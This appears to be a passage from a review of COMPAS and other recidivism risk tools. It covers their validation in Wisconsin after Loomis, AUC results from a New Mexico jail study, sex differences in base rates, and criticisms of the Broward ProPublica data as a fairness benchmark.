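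When the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult COMPAS in *Loomis*, no one had completed a validation study on a Wisconsin population. *How May U.S. Courts Scrutinize Their Recidivism Risk Assessment Tools?* (2025) quotes the warnings the court required, which say that COMPAS compares defendants with a national sample and that agencies must keep monitoring and re-norming such tools. Eight years after the ruling, Loudermilk Bhatia (2024) analyzed data from the state's Department of Corrections in the thesis *Artificial Intelligence and Recidivism* and found that the scores were generally valid, though sentence lengths did not always correspond to them. Loudermilk Bhatia still called for rigorous external validation.

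The most recent study, Severson's 2026 draft on a New Mexico jail, reports an AUC of 0.585 for misconduct in custody. This is well below the Broward figures for recidivism, partly because it uses three security levels instead of ten scores. Misconduct occurred in 10% of minimum-security bookings, 17% of medium-security bookings and 27% of maximum-security bookings. But people at higher levels also stayed longer, and the rate of infractions per day in jail was only 2% higher at medium security than at minimum.

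Women and men in that jail had nearly the same rate of misconduct, at 14.6% and 14.3% of bookings. In Broward, a given recidivism score means less risk for women than for men because women reoffend less often. Without such a difference in base rates, a security level in the jail may mean much the same risk for both sexes. Whether COMPAS overstates women's risk therefore depends on what an agency uses it to predict.

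*The Likelihood Ratio Wall* notes that many validation studies report AUC but not how often a "high-risk" label is correct. It cites a review of 19 tools in which the median AUC for violent recidivism was 0.68, so Broward's ranking accuracy is ordinary. To learn whether its scores overstate women's risk, a county needs reoffending rates at each score from its own recent records, separately for women and men. The AUC within each sex can't show this.

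### The Broward data as a benchmark

Researchers often use ProPublica's files only to show that a new fairness method works. Bao and colleagues argue that the data are badly suited to this. One of Bao's coauthors, Angela Zhou, had tested the cross-group AUC on the same defendants two years earlier.

They object to the outcomes and inputs, and also to the group labels. They cite a study in which officers recorded the same person's race inconsistently unless they had recorded the person as Black. Broward's data also treat Hispanic as a race, so a defendant can't be recorded as both Hispanic and white. Such mislabeling can blur the line between white and Hispanic defendants, and it affects every comparison between groups, including those that use AUC.

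A method that equalises error rates in these files may not equalise them in reality, because the files don't reliably record who offended. Some researchers test whether their method tolerates errors by adding artificial ones to the data, but in doing so they treat the original records as correct. Bao and colleagues also stress that judges can ignore or override a score, so a fairer algorithm doesn't guarantee fairer decisions. They ask researchers to work with people who know the criminal justice system and to state the values behind their choice of measure.

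The problem persists in two papers from 2026. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* uses the violent file with the inflated base rate, though it presents its COMPAS results as an illustration and doesn't claim that they represent modern tools. Only a third of the 60,789 observations in *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* are recidivism scores. Each assessment produced three scores, so the rest are presumably for violence and failure to appear. The same person can also appear several times. For both reasons, the sample is closer in size to ProPublica's than it sounds. The paper counts any score of 5 or more as high risk, whichever outcome the score was meant to predict.
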